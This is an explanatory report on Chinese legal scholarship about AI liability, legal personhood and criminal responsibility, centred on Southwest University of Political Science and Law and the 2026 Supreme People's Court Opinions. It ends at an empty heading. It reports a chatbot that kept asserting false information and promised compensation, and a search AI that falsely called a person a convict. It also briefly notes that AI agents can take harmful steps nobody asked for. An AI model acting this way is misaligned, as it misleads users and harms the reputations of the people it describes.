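# Research on AI liability and legal personhood at the School of AI Law, Southwest University of Political Science and Law

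## What is the School of AI Law, and who does this research?

Southwest University of Political Science and Law (SWUPL) is a public, law-focused university in Chongqing, south-western China. According to Chongqing Government's *Southwest University of Political Science and Law* (2026), it has more than 25,000 students and more than 2,000 staff, and is the oldest higher-education institution for politics and law founded by the People's Republic. Its School of AI Law (人工智能法学院) specialises in the law of artificial intelligence. Scholars there and elsewhere at SWUPL write about whether an AI system could hold rights or commit a crime, who should pay when one causes harm, and what a Chinese statute on AI should contain.

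### Origins and teaching

The school's founding is usually dated to December 2017, though this date is best treated as provisional. The school was certainly running by August 2019, when its dean, Chen Liang, hosted a session at a youth forum of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, as recorded in Northwest University of Political Science and Law's *Vice-President Qi Si and others were invited to attend the Youth Forum* (2019).

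If the December 2017 date is right, the school opened five months after the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. The plan called for more study of the legal, ethical and social questions that AI raises, and for laws and regulations to address them. It also backed "smart courts", which would use AI to gather evidence and analyse cases. A law school devoted to AI fits these aims well, and the timing makes the plan a plausible reason for its founding, though not a proven one.

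The clearest evidence about teaching comes from the networks the school has joined. It was one of twelve initiators of the Global Federation for Artificial Intelligence Law Education, along with the law schools of Renmin, Wuhan, Zhejiang and Fudan universities and the University of Macau. Wuhan University's *Law School joined the Global Federation for Artificial Intelligence Law Education* reports that the founding conference took place in Guangzhou on 20 August, without giving the year, and that the first council had 66 law schools and research institutions. The conference approved a draft charter, then discussed methods for empirical research on AI law. The notice lists SWUPL's school only as an initiator, which is evidence of its standing among law schools but not much evidence of what its students learn.

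The School of AI Law also belongs to a second network, which focuses on teaching. The journalist Zhao (2026) reported in *92家高校及科研院所联合成立高校人工智能法律实训联盟* that 92 universities and institutes formed an alliance in June 2026 for practical legal training with AI. The School is listed first among the members. Wang Huaiyong, a vice-president of SWUPL, said at the launch that the alliance would help with scattered training materials, inconsistent course standards and weak links between teaching and practice. The launch was partly a product showcase, since all three demonstration classes used the training system of Xiaobaogong, a legal AI company whose founder is a law professor at South China Normal University. Yan Hui, who taught the civil-law class, works in another SWUPL unit, an institute for legal technology.

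Teaching about AI at SWUPL extends beyond the School of AI Law. The university also runs a joint bachelor's class in law and cyberspace security with Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Hualong Net's *全国44支高校队伍同场竞技 共探人工智能时代复合型法治人才培养新路径* (2026) reports that a student from that class spoke for the contestants at a national AI-law competition in November 2026, where finalists presented AI agents they had built for legal advice, document drafting, case searches and compliance checks. SWUPL's president, Lin Wei, described a commercial purpose for this teaching to Xu, Bai and colleagues (2024) in *专访西南政法大学校长林维*, saying that universities can train people specifically for the AI industry and give AI companies legal support.

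### The authors and their affiliations

The names Chen Liang, Hou Dongde and Zheng Zhifeng recur in this research. Their ties to the school differ, and for two of them there is little documentation.

Chen, who was dean in 2019, has the firmest link to the school, but Chen's posts in 2023 and now are unconfirmed. In 2023, the journal *Digital Law* (数字法治) published Chen's article on the difficulty of making AI legislation systematic. Hou published an article on the basic questions and structure of an AI law the same year. Both articles are in the references of *人工智能法* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of short essays by academics from several universities. The references don't list affiliations, and Hou's position within the university is also unconfirmed.

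Zheng's affiliations are better documented, and they make it harder to credit the school with this work. Two of Zheng's papers came out in 2024, each in the fourth issue of a leading law journal. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (Zheng, 2024) deals with harm from deploying and using an AI product or service, and its byline lists SWUPL's Institute of Science and Technology Law. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (Zheng, 2024) deals with makers' liability for defective AI products, and its byline lists SWUPL's Civil and Commercial Law School. In the May 2024 essays by Yang and colleagues, Zheng signs as a professor at the Institute of Science and Technology Law. The School of AI Law does not appear in any of these three publications.

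Authors choose which post to list in a byline. Professors can hold more than one post, and they move, so Zheng may have had a connection with the School of AI Law that these papers do not show. Still, the evidence supports calling the work "Zheng's" or "research at SWUPL", but not "the school's".

A matching byline would not make an article an institutional position either. Scholars in this field argue with one another under their own names. In the 2024 essays, Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law cites Chen to support the view that an AI statute should not be divided into separate rules for algorithms, computing power and data. Han also rejects Hou's proposal that the statute should cover scientific research, arguing that it would burden university laboratories with risk assessments and data-quality duties.

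### How scholars reach lawmakers

Much of this writing is aimed at legislators. In *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, Wang Liming (2018) urged the drafters of China's Civil Code, the statute that now contains most of the country's private law, to respond to AI. Wang listed personality rights (a person's rights over name, likeness, reputation and privacy), property in data, intellectual property and liability for harm as areas to address, and also wanted the Code to leave new technologies room to develop. The Code took effect in January 2021.

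Others argue their views in newspapers and speeches. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi Jianzhong, a vice-president of China University of Political Science and Law and a government adviser, argued for AI legislation in the Communist Party's legal newspaper in December 2025.

Some academics take the bolder approach of drafting the statute themselves. In June 2023 the State Council's yearly legislative plan listed a draft AI law among the bills to prepare for the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which passes most Chinese statutes between the Congress's annual sessions. A team led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a Model AI Law in August 2023 and later a version 2.0. Seven universities, including China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Scholars' Draft of March 2024. Neither text has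 official standing, but both give official drafters finished clauses to copy, cut or reject.

Consultation is the most direct way for research to influence court rules, but its influence is also the hardest to trace. The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, consulted scholars while preparing the 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes that it published in September 2026 (the 2026 Opinions). People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) lists scholars among those the drafting group heard from, along with local courts, industry representatives and government departments. In its own announcement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), the court thanks experts as a group. Neither account names an individual or links an article to anyone's research, so a resemblance between a SWUPL proposal and one of the court's rules is weak evidence that the proposal led to the rule.

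A large output does not establish influence, and some Chinese scholars doubt the quality of much of this work. Liu Yanhong (2019), in *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判*, observed that publications on AI in criminal law had increased sharply from 2017, perhaps because of the State Council's plan. Liu criticized much of this research for pairing "AI" with "law" arbitrarily, inventing problems, and presenting questions of policy or engineering as legal theory. This criticism is now weaker for research on compensation, because courts have since had to decide real cases about face-swapping and false statements by chatbots. It remains stronger for theories of the criminal responsibility of machines, which Liu singled out as the showiest growth area of the time.

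### Legal subjects and standards of liability

Chinese private law starts from a short list of legal subjects, meaning those who can hold rights and bear duties. The Civil Code recognises three kinds:

- Natural persons are human beings, who have the capacity to hold rights from birth until death.
- Legal persons are organisations, such as companies and universities, that own property and owe debts in their own name.
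- Unincorporated organisations, such as partnerships, can also act in their own name but lack full separate personality; if their assets run out, the founders or investors generally owe the rest.

An AI system is none of these. Under present law it cannot own anything or be sued, so anyone it harms has to bring a claim against a human or organisation connected with it. The 2026 Opinions therefore refer to the liability of developers, providers and users.

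Whether such a claim succeeds depends heavily on which of three standards applies. Under *fault liability*, the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take due care, as when a pedestrian proves that the cyclist who hit them was looking at a phone. Under *presumed fault*, the defendant is liable unless they prove that they took due care, as the occupier must when a flowerpot falls from their balcony onto a passer-by. Under *no-fault liability*, the defendant is liable even if they took due care. The keeper of a dog that bites a visitor therefore pays however well they trained it, although the Code reduces or removes liability if the visitor provoked the bite deliberately or through gross negligence.

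These differences matter more for AI than for everyday objects such as flowerpots, because a person harmed by a model's output rarely knows how the developer trained or tested it. Under the fault standard, that person has to find out. Presumed fault instead requires the developer, which holds the records, to show that it was not at fault. No-fault liability applies regardless of care, so a careful firm owes as much as a careless one for the same harm. These trade-offs explain the appeal of using different standards for different levels of risk, as Zheng and others propose.

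Article 3 of the 2026 Opinions requires courts to apply the fault standard in Article 1165 of the Civil Code unless a statute expressly provides for presumed fault or no-fault liability. To decide whether a defendant was at fault, and how seriously, judges are to weigh the setting in which the AI operated, its degree of autonomy, the transparency of the technology, and the possible extent of the harm. They also consider what developers and providers did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the result.

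### What the 2026 Opinions are

In 2025 the court set up a drafting group, which studied existing law and policy, asked local courts for their views, reviewed the AI questions that judges had sent to the court system's internal question-and-answer service, compared decided cases and looked at foreign practice. The court's judicial committee, its highest decision-making body, then read the draft line by line. At the committee's request, the drafters added protection for the names and likenesses of the dead, in response to services that "revive" them with AI, and a separate article on crimes committed with AI. The Opinions took effect on the day of publication, 7 September 2026.

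Their five parts contain, in order, two articles of principle, nine on harm to people and their rights (Articles 3 to 11), five on intellectual property, four on procedure and crime, and four on how courts should organise the work.

A member of the judicial committee, quoted in People's Court Daily, called the Opinions a "normative document". Such a document is not a statute, which comes from the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, and it ranks a step below the court's formal judicial interpretations, which judges may cite as the legal basis of a ruling. A judge who follows the Opinions still decides the case under the Civil Code or another statute, but can use the Opinions to explain how that statute applies to AI.

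For example, the Opinions contain no article on the "red flag" rule, under which an online service shares liability with a user if it knew or should have known of the user's wrongdoing and did nothing. But the committee said that courts may still apply the rule to AI companies, because it is already in Article 1197 of the Code.

In practice the guidance carries considerable weight. The highest court issued it to every court in the country, and Article 22 backs it with supervision of lower courts' work and a national library of model cases. The court deliberately left some of the most contested questions open, including whether AI output can be copyrighted and when training on protected works counts as fair use. It plans to guide judges on these questions through reference cases and written answers until it is ready to set a rule.

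China still had no general AI law when the Opinions appeared, and the Supreme People's Court gave this in its announcement as the reason for making full use of existing statutes. *中国人工智能立法* (2026), a June essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, notes that China has committed itself to further research on an AI law and to moving ahead with drafting. Li Shuguang, dean of Tianjin University's law school, was still calling for faster work on a basic AI law at an event on 20 September, more than three years after the State Council had put a draft on its list (Chen 2026, *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题*). Both of Zheng's 2024 papers offer advice on what that future law should say, according to their abstracts.

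## Can an AI system be a legal subject or commit a crime?

Under present Chinese law, an AI system cannot be a legal subject or commit a crime. The Civil Code does not include AI systems among its legal subjects, and the Criminal Law punishes only human beings and organisations. Scholars disagree about whether a future statute should change this. Much of their debate dates from 2018 and 2019, before chatbots were in everyday use, but they can now test their arguments against the facts of a more recent lawsuit in Hangzhou.

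### The Hangzhou hallucination case

On 29 June 2025 a user asked a chatbot app about applying to a college and received wrong information about one of the college's campuses. When the user objected, the app's replies still stated that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if this was wrong. The replies acknowledged the mistake only after the user supplied the college's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that built and ran the app, according to 浙江法治报 (2026), a Zhejiang legal newspaper.

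The company replied that a model had generated the text, so there was no declaration of intent (a statement by which someone takes on a legal commitment). It also said that it had taken due care and that the user had suffered no actual loss.

The court held that an AI system has no civil status and so cannot make a declaration of intent. The promise also did not bind the company, partly because something without that status cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger. According to 浙江法治报's April report, a provider must warn users prominently about the service's limits and use the industry's usual technical measures to make answers more reliable. The company had done both, so the court found no fault. It also found no harm to the user's rights, and dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the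 judgment to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. Neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, the court also classified the app's output as a service rather than a product, which matters because makers can owe compensation for defective products without being at fault.

The reasoning about the promise is open to question. A vending machine has no legal status either, yet the shop that installs it must honour the displayed price, so lack of status cannot be the only reason the company escaped liability. A better reason is that the company never set up its chatbot to offer compensation. A firm that deploys a chatbot to quote prices would have a weaker defence. Shi Guanbin of Hainan University had already argued in *人工智能民事主体资格论* (2019) that the law can treat a program's output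 as an expression of human will. By contrast, a draft robot law that the firm Dentons prepared for Russia would have let robots act as people's agents, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Global giant ponders role of Russian robots*.

A Nanjing court held a provider liable without giving the AI any additional legal status. A search platform had displayed an AI answer stating that a person named Li had received three years in prison for causing an explosion, along with Li's photograph. Workers' Daily (2026), in *"AI幻觉"一本正经地胡编乱造，侵权责任谁担？*, reports that the court regarded the platform as the producer and publisher of the answer and ordered it to apologise in writing. CCTV News reported that, under the 2026 Opinions, liability for such output depends on what the provider does after the injured person notifies it.

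### Arguments against status

Zhao Wanyi, a commercial-law scholar associated with SWUPL, argued against legal status for robots in 2018, though the affiliation printed on that article is unconfirmed. In Shi's summary, Zhao relies on these premises:

- Robots are a result of human activity and lack the human capacity for will, which involves perceiving, observing, judging and choosing.
- They have none of the conscience, ethics, religion or customs that a responsible subject needs.
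- They are not alive.

Zhao concludes that robots should not have the same legal status as people. In *人工智能是适格的刑事责任主体吗？* (2019), Ye Liangfang of Zhejiang University quotes a passage that explains the second premise: a robot only derives patterns from programmed repetition, so it has no inner sense with which to tell good from evil.

Zhao's premises rule out equality with human beings but not a more limited status like a company's, since the law treats companies as subjects even though they are not alive and have no conscience. Wu Handong, an intellectual-property scholar, rejected even that limited status for robots, arguing that a robot, unlike a company, is not a group of people with a will of its own. Shi replies that the law already gives full status to people who cannot reason or act for themselves, such as infants.

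Feng Jie examines the comparison with companies more closely in *人工智能体法律主体地位的法理反思* (2019), which is not SWUPL work, as Feng's byline gives Tianjin University of Commerce. Feng holds that a legal subject must meet two conditions. The factual condition is will, meaning the ability to recognise a right or duty and to choose or adjust one's conduct in response. The normative condition is that lawmakers have good reason to grant the status.

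Companies meet the factual condition indirectly. The law attributes the acts of a company's officers to the company, so there is always a human will behind what it does. They meet the normative condition because separate personality is useful to people, as it keeps the company's debts apart from its investors' own money.

Animals meet neither condition. A chimpanzee can recognise itself in a mirror and learn that taking another's banana leads to a blow, but it does not learn that taking the banana is *wrong*. Feng argues that robots are in the same position, because an algorithm treats a prohibition only as a consequence to avoid, and a robot has no human officer whose will the law could attribute to it. On this view, robots are closer to animals than to companies.

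The claim about norms is the weak point. Current language models can explain the difference between what is forbidden and what is merely costly, and apply it to new cases. People still dispute whether this is understanding or imitation, but the chimpanzee is no longer an obvious comparison. Feng's other argument, about money, does not depend on the claim about norms.

### Who would pay?

A robot starts with no property, so Feng asks who would pay a judgment against it. Its owner, maker or user could pay, in which case the robot is their tool. They could set up a compensation fund, but then the fund is the legal person that pays. Or they could buy compulsory insurance, as car owners do, but insuring a car does not require making it a legal person.

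Feng also warns that legal status for robots could help their owners dodge liability. Feng compares this to a dog owner who sets aside a sum, calls it the dog's own property, and tells a bitten passer-by to expect nothing more.

Shi sees no theoretical obstacle to giving robots legal status and proposes a new kind of legal subject that people would still own. Each robot would leave the factory with compulsory insurance, which would serve the same purpose as a company's registered capital. The owner would hold whatever the robot earned. If the robot harmed someone, compensation would come first from the insurance and then from the earnings. After a payout, the owner could insure the robot again, but if insurers refused, it could no longer take part in civil dealings. An owner who let it do so uninsured would be jointly liable for all the consequences.

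Suppose a robot with 1 million yuan of insurance and 200,000 yuan in earnings causes a loss of 3 million. The victim would receive 1.2 million. Shi makes the owner jointly liable only when the robot is uninsured, so the victim would apparently bear the remaining 1.8 million. If the robot were insured but had no legal status, the victim could collect the 1 million and then pursue the owner or maker for the rest, if the ordinary rules made them liable. Legal status thus caps the owner's losses. A cap may be useful if it encourages investment, but a statute can set one directly, as Article 1244 of the Civil Code already allows for highly dangerous activities.

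Shi does not think legal status for AI is urgent. Existing law can protect AI-generated works by treating the AI as a human's tool, and product liability or insurance can deal with self-driving cars. Shi found nobody who had proposed legal status as the answer to self-driving crashes.

Sun Na of Xi'an Jiaotong University proposes guardianship instead. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* (2024) would use a legal fiction to treat an AI as a person of limited capacity, the Civil Code's category for children aged eight and over and adults who only partly understand their own conduct. This would change little about who pays. Under Article 1188, compensation comes first from the ward's own property and the guardian pays the rest, so the guardian of an AI with no property would pay everything. A guardian who has carried out its duties may owe less. The guardian would presumably be the provider or user, whom the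 injured person can already sue.

Unlike insurance, guardianship provides a rule for deciding which contracts are binding. Under Article 145, people of limited capacity can make deals suited to their understanding, while most other deals need their guardian's approval. Applied to AI shopping agents, the rule could make routine purchases binding at once and require the user's consent for others. It would not have helped the user in Hangzhou, because the company, as guardian, would have refused to approve a promise of 100,000 yuan.

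Other authors also favour a legal fiction but leave more of the detail open. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* calls it the only workable solution and says the law would need rules for creating and ending AI subjects, supervising them, giving them property and making them liable. The more cautious *论机器人的法律人格* (2018) would keep AI as an object in principle and treat it as a subject only in specific situations. In *智能机器人法律人格问题论析* (2018), Sun Zhanli of Guangdong University of Finance and Economics expects the law to move towards a fiction in stages as machines become more autonomous. Robots might first hold particular rights such as copyright, whose benefits would in effect go to the public domain.

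Under any of these proposals, a human or a company would still have to provide the money. Liu Yanhong objects that insurance and funds remain human property whatever the law calls them. Liu also asks whether developers would need an AI's consent before altering its code, and whether an AI could sue a developer who took its copyright. In *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, Hong Wu likewise finds that legal status for AI offers no coherent basis for compensation, and prefers to judge the conduct of the people involved.

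Some research at SWUPL also supports a new legal status for AI. In a 2025 conference paper on copyright, *On the Ownership of the Rights of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Works*, Li Yaze of the university's Civil and Commercial Law School argues that the law recognises only people and organisations as owners, while AI output may be neither what the developer planned nor what the user controlled. Treating AI as a tool can therefore leave a work without a clear owner. Li concludes that the law needs a quasi-subject and recommends more research on a joint "human-AI" subject.

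Yet Li's own scheme would work just as well without treating the AI as a quasi-subject, because it gives the AI no copyright, income or liability. Users would receive copyright for shaping the output, developers would receive a share of the income, and users, developers and platforms would bear liability.

Some of Li's claims about other sources are also doubtful. Li says the EU's AI Act assigns responsibility to "digital legal persons", but the Act has no such category and places its duties on those who supply or use AI. Li also credits Wu Handong with proposing limited legal personality for AI, whereas Feng and Shi, citing a 2017 article, list Wu among the opponents.

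Whether a robot counts as a person or a thing can affect which country's law applies to it, as well as compensation. Mei Ao of SWUPL's International Law School examines cross-border cases in *Property Law of Intelligent Robots from the Perspective of Conflict of Laws*. In the tradition Mei describes, the law governing a person follows that person abroad, while a thing is governed by the law of the place where it is located.

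### Can an AI be an offender?

Some criminal lawyers think a future AI could be a legal subject. In *人工知能時代における刑事責任の変遷*, an article translated into Japanese, Liu Xianquan of East China University of Political Science and Law divides the history of AI into the eras of ordinary robots, weak AI and strong AI, the last of which has not yet arrived. In a passage that Ye quotes, Liu and Hu Hejia argue that a robot could develop awareness and will through deep learning, and that if it then did serious harm outside the limits of its programming, it should bear criminal responsibility itself. Supporters and opponents of this view agree that an AI acting within its programming is a tool, and that its developer or user is responsible for the crime.

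Ye complains that most opponents show only that today's AI is too weak, which leaves open the possibility that future AI will qualify. Ye therefore tries to prove that no AI ever could, using arguments from cognition, consciousness and emotion.

On cognition, Ye says that AI masters single domains by brute force, as IBM's Deep Blue did in chess. Ye adds that it lacks the common sense children absorb over many years and has no way to reach new knowledge. This argument no longer holds, because a single model can now work across law, medicine and software, and AI has proved theorems that no human had proved.

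Ye argues that an AI system cannot be guilty of a crime because it cannot be conscious. Guilt requires the ability to control one's conduct, which for Ye requires free will and therefore consciousness. Ye argues that consciousness develops as a human being grows up, so engineers cannot install it and it cannot arise by itself in a machine. Ye adds that even a well-equipped driverless car does not move until a person starts it. But Ye also says that scientists know very little about how consciousness arises, which makes it hard to show that a machine could never have it. The car example is no stronger, because the person who starts the car may not make the decisions during the journey.

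Ye's point about emotion is harder to answer. Following the philosopher Jeremy Bentham and the German jurist Feuerbach, Ye treats punishment as a threat of pain that outweighs the pleasure of the crime. Scholars have suggested punishing AI by deleting its data, rewriting its program or permanently destroying it, but none of these penalties can frighten a system that has no feelings.

Supporters could reply that retraining changes an AI's behaviour without making it afraid. Liu Yanhong has a good answer, which is that retraining is repair. Service centres delete data, replace software and scrap faulty devices every day without a criminal conviction.

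Supporters also appeal to precedent. European courts tried animals in more than 200 recorded cases between the ninth and nineteenth centuries, including one in 1522 against rats accused of eating a parish's barley. Ye regards a return to such trials as a step backwards, since they deterred neither animals nor people. Companies are a better precedent, but Ye points out that a fine on a company reaches its shareholders, who can improve how it is run. A fine on an AI might put similar pressure on its owner, though fining the owner directly would be simpler.

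Liu Yanhong argues more broadly that the debate is about a false problem. Scholars had cited a 2015 death at a Volkswagen plant as a killing by a robot, but the machine was ordinary equipment running an automatic routine. They had also taken seriously Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to the robot Sophia, which Liu regards as a publicity stunt. Liu also questions why AI would accept rules written by today's lawyers if it became more intelligent than people.

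Shi takes this criticism seriously. Shi notes that by 2019 SWUPL, which had built its School of AI Law out of its applied law school, was preparing to award master's and doctoral degrees in the subject, so it was more urgent to decide what the field should study. Shi argues that it should study present-day AI, because making laws for a superintelligence would be foolish. Liu's criticism still does not address a large middle ground. AI agents can already take harmful steps that nobody asked for while remaining well within human control.

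Jia Jian, of SWUPL's Law School, reversed the usual question in *被害者視角* (2021) by asking on what basis criminal law might protect AI as a victim. But the law can protect something without making it a legal subject. As Feng notes, the Criminal Law already punishes people for destroying property, even though the property has no rights.

### When are makers and users guilty?

In *刑事合规视野下人工智能的刑法评价进路*, Yu Chong of China University of Political Science and Law argues that criminal law should judge the developer's conduct and not the AI's. Yu wants companies to keep their algorithms explainable and their data transparent, so investigators can trace a bad decision to the human fault behind it.

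Intent raises few new problems, since a person who uses AI to commit fraud is guilty of fraud. People's Court Daily illustrates Article 20 of the 2026 Opinions with a driver who switches on assisted driving, uses a privately fitted device to evade the system's monitoring and causes an accident. Under the Opinions, courts should also be cautious about innovative conduct in developing and applying AI, and punish only conduct that is already a crime.

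Negligence is more difficult, because an AI may do harm in a way that nobody predicted. In *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (2026), Zhou Guangquan of Tsinghua University argues that negligence requires that the maker could have foreseen some danger, even if its form and the details of the accident were uncertain. A vague sense of unease is not enough. The maker then has a duty to gather information about the risks and to design a reasonable, systematic plan for excluding them, given the technology of the time. Zhou emphasizes whether the maker could have avoided the harm, and accepts that some risks are permissible.

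*论智能辅助场景下交通事故的刑事责任* works out the consequences for assisted driving. Suppose a car hits a stationary lorry because the car's software failed to detect it. Investigators can use everything they learn after the crash to identify the defect, but when they ask whether the AI provider or carmaker could have foreseen it, they must consider only what was technically knowable beforehand. A negligent AI provider or carmaker may be guilty of negligently causing death or serious injury, but not of the separate offence of causing a traffic accident. If the software asked the driver to take over and the driver did nothing, the driver may be guilty of the traffic offence. Where the driver and the companies were all negligent, the article would apply the traffic offence's thresholds of harm to limit when the companies are guilty too.

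Nobody can be convicted for some deaths, even so, for example when the maker planned for the risks as well as the technology allowed and the driver stayed alert throughout. Punishing the AI would provide an offender only in name. Criminal law accepts the same result when a patient dies despite a surgeon's care, and the family does not need a conviction to claim compensation.

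## Who should pay when an AI system causes harm?

When an AI system causes harm, the law has to decide which of the people and companies behind it should pay and what an injured person must prove against them. Zheng Zhifeng wrote about accidents with self-driving cars in 2018 and harm from medical AI in 2023, then published two proposals on liability for AI in 2024. One concerns *application liability*, for harm from deploying and using AI, and the other would update *product liability*, for harm from defective products. Their abstracts outline rules for a future statute. The Supreme People's Court had to answer many of the same questions under existing law in the 2026 Opinions, and some of its answers differ from Zheng's.

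### Application liability

Zheng starts from three roles that a future AI law would define: developer, provider and user. Zheng argues that the developer should not be the first defendant and gives three reasons, labelled relief, "one-stop" and risk.

A hospital's diagnostic software shows how these reasons probably work. A patient harmed by a wrong diagnosis knows the hospital but may never learn who trained the model, and that developer may be abroad or short of money. A claim against the hospital or its software supplier gives the patient a defendant they can identify and sue, and one lawsuit instead of several. The hospital and supplier also chose to deploy the software and they benefit from it, which is a reason for them to bear the risk.

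The developer might still have to pay, because a provider that had paid could presumably try to recover the money from it. A company that both builds and runs a chatbot is a provider anyway. But often only the developer can repair the model, and it would be under little pressure to do so if its licence barred providers from making such claims.

Zheng would define "provider" and "user" separately for products and services, probably because users have more control over products. The buyer of a household robot decides where to use it, while the user of an online chatbot controls little beyond the prompt, because the company runs the model on its own servers and can change it at any time.

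Zheng finds a single standard of liability for all AI too rigid, and would match the standard to the risk:

- High-risk AI would carry no-fault liability.
- Limited-risk AI would carry presumed fault.
- Low-risk AI would carry ordinary fault liability.

Zheng believes no-fault liability for high-risk AI would compensate victims fully, spread the technology's risks fairly and avoid a conflict within the liability system. The conflict is probably with product liability, which already applies without fault. If courts judged dangerous AI services by fault, two patients harmed by the same diagnostic model could face different standards because one hospital bought it as part of a scanner and the other used it online.

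The main objection to strict liability is that it could hinder innovation. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua University, interviewed in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), welcomed the court's choice of fault liability because companies would not constantly face blame. Cheng Zijiao (2026), a commentator at the Beijing News, argued in *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* that strict liability for all AI systems would crush open-source communities and small developers before it hurt large firms. Zheng's tiers partly address this objection, since most chatbots and recommendation tools would presumably fall outside the top tier. A small company selling medical AI would still need insurance against harm it could not have prevented.

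### Should risk decide the standard?

Xu Rongling (2025), of an internet-law institute in Hangzhou, rejects the tiers themselves in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*. Xu traces them to the European Union, which grades AI systems by risk to regulate them. Xu argues that such grading belongs in administrative law, and that tort law, which compensates people for wrongs, should instead vary its rules according to which right the defendant harmed. China's Personal Information Protection Law already does this by presuming fault when a company's handling of personal information causes harm, whatever technology the company used.

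Two hypothetical cases illustrate Xu's point. Suppose a regulator lists recruitment software as high-risk and a general chatbot as low-risk. An applicant who lost a day's wages because of a software error could claim compensation without proving fault, but the family of someone who died after following the chatbot's advice on a drug dose would have to prove fault.

Xu accepts that private lawsuits deal badly with some AI risks, since the damage may be severe, those responsible may never be sued, and information is expensive to obtain. Xu would leave risks to the public interest mainly to regulators and extend tort law to new kinds of risk only where necessary, through a provision stated as a general principle.

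Zheng begins to reply in the abstract, saying that grading liability by risk fits the general principles of tort law. The Civil Code supports this. It names nuclear accidents, aircraft and high-voltage electricity, and imposes no-fault liability for them because these activities are unusually dangerous.

But the Code's categories all involve physical danger, whereas a regulator may call an AI system high-risk because it threatens equality or privacy. Zheng's case is therefore strongest for systems that can injure people or destroy property, and Xu's is stronger for other systems. A statute could combine the two approaches by reserving no-fault liability for high-risk AI that causes death, injury or property damage.

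The 2026 Opinions do not adopt the tiers. Where the default fault standard applies, risk is only one factor that judges weigh. Sun Haoliang (2026), a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* that providers of high-risk medical or financial AI owe a higher duty of care, but the standard of liability stays the same. A supplier of diagnostic software would have to test it more thoroughly than a supplier of a photo filter would, but the patient would still have to show what the supplier failed to do.

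The court's approach differs from Zheng's, but the court was not judging the proposal. Article 1166 of the Civil Code allows no-fault liability only where a statute provides for it, so the court could not have created Zheng's top tier.

### Can the output of an AI be a product?

Who should pay also depends heavily on whether a harmful AI counts as a product. Zheng argues that a product does not have to be a physical object, that information an AI generates may itself be a product, and that lawmakers should classify each type of AI as a product or a service. A dose that an AI calculates and an infusion pump then delivers looks much more like a product than a chatbot's answer about a college campus does.

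Sun describes a narrower category under the Opinions, in which product liability covers AI built into a physical object, such as a self-driving car, because it directly affects people's bodies and property. Generative AI mainly produces digital information and does not directly cause physical injury, so the fault standard applies in principle. That reasoning is weak for the infusion pump, because a number on a screen sets a drug dose that enters a patient's vein within minutes.

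Article 7 of the Opinions has a special rule for content that harms someone's reputation, privacy or similar personal rights. The injured person notifies the provider, with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. If the provider does not promptly take steps such as stopping the model from generating the content, it must compensate for the harm. A user who deliberately gets the model to produce such content is also liable.

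The court adapted this from the rule for websites that host other people's posts. Sun notes that, unlike the website rule, the adapted rule does not require the notice to include a web address, because a chatbot's answer is not on a page that the provider can take down. According to Cheng, Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, said the rule applies only after notice because a model's output depends on its training data, its parameters and the user's prompt, and there is too much of it for a provider to predict and check every answer.

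Zheng's scheme could treat victims better before they notify the provider. If a chatbot classed as limited-risk AI falsely called someone a convicted criminal, its provider would have to prove that it had taken due care from the start. Under Article 7, the provider would have to act only once the victim complained, unless the "red flag" rule for obvious wrongdoing applied.

The Opinions require more of developers in copyright cases. A copyright owner must first show that the AI generated the disputed content and that this content is substantially similar to the owner's work. Sun Mantao's *开源创新能有多大容错空间？* (2026) explains that a developer denying infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model runs, because outsiders cannot obtain it. This gives copyright owners more help with evidence than Article 7 gives victims of false accusations.

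### Defects in systems that learn

Traditional product liability depends on a product's condition when it leaves the maker. Under the Product Quality Law as it stood when Zheng wrote, a product was defective if it posed an unreasonable danger or failed to meet an applicable safety standard. The maker had a defence if the defect did not exist when the product went on the market, or if the science of the time could not have revealed it. Both defences are awkward to apply to software that changes after sale.

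Zheng wants the legislature to revise that law while it drafts the AI law, so that the rules on safety and compensation match. Technical standards should cover the new safety needs of AI. When courts decide whether a danger is unreasonable, they should consider the product's description, its capacity to learn, its updates and the influence of other products. For instance, a driving system might become dangerous because another company's map service sends it wrong speed limits.

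The Opinions contain a similar but shorter test: according to Sun, courts consider the nature and purpose of the AI product, its ability to learn by itself and how much control the user has over it. Regulators have begun to supply the standards that Zheng called for. Liu Xi (2026) reports in *“临危甩锅”成历史！* that a compulsory national safety standard for assisted driving, published in June, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

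Zheng argues that a maker's defence that a defect arose after sale must take account of updates and self-learning. Suppose a car brakes properly when sold, but an update six months later makes it ignore stationary lorries. If only the date of sale counted, the maker could use this defence even though its own engineers had introduced the defect. It is sensible to hold a maker responsible for changes it sends to the car.

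The second defence, for *development risks*, could be even more damaging to victims. Developers often discover a model's failures only after many people have used it, so a maker could plausibly argue that no test available at the time of sale would have found them. Zheng would keep the defence but limit it by treating AI of different risk levels differently and requiring makers to keep observing their products. The Civil Code already obliges makers to warn customers or recall a product once they find a defect. A duty to observe would go further, because a company could no longer avoid that obligation by failing to look for defects.

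### Proving what caused the harm

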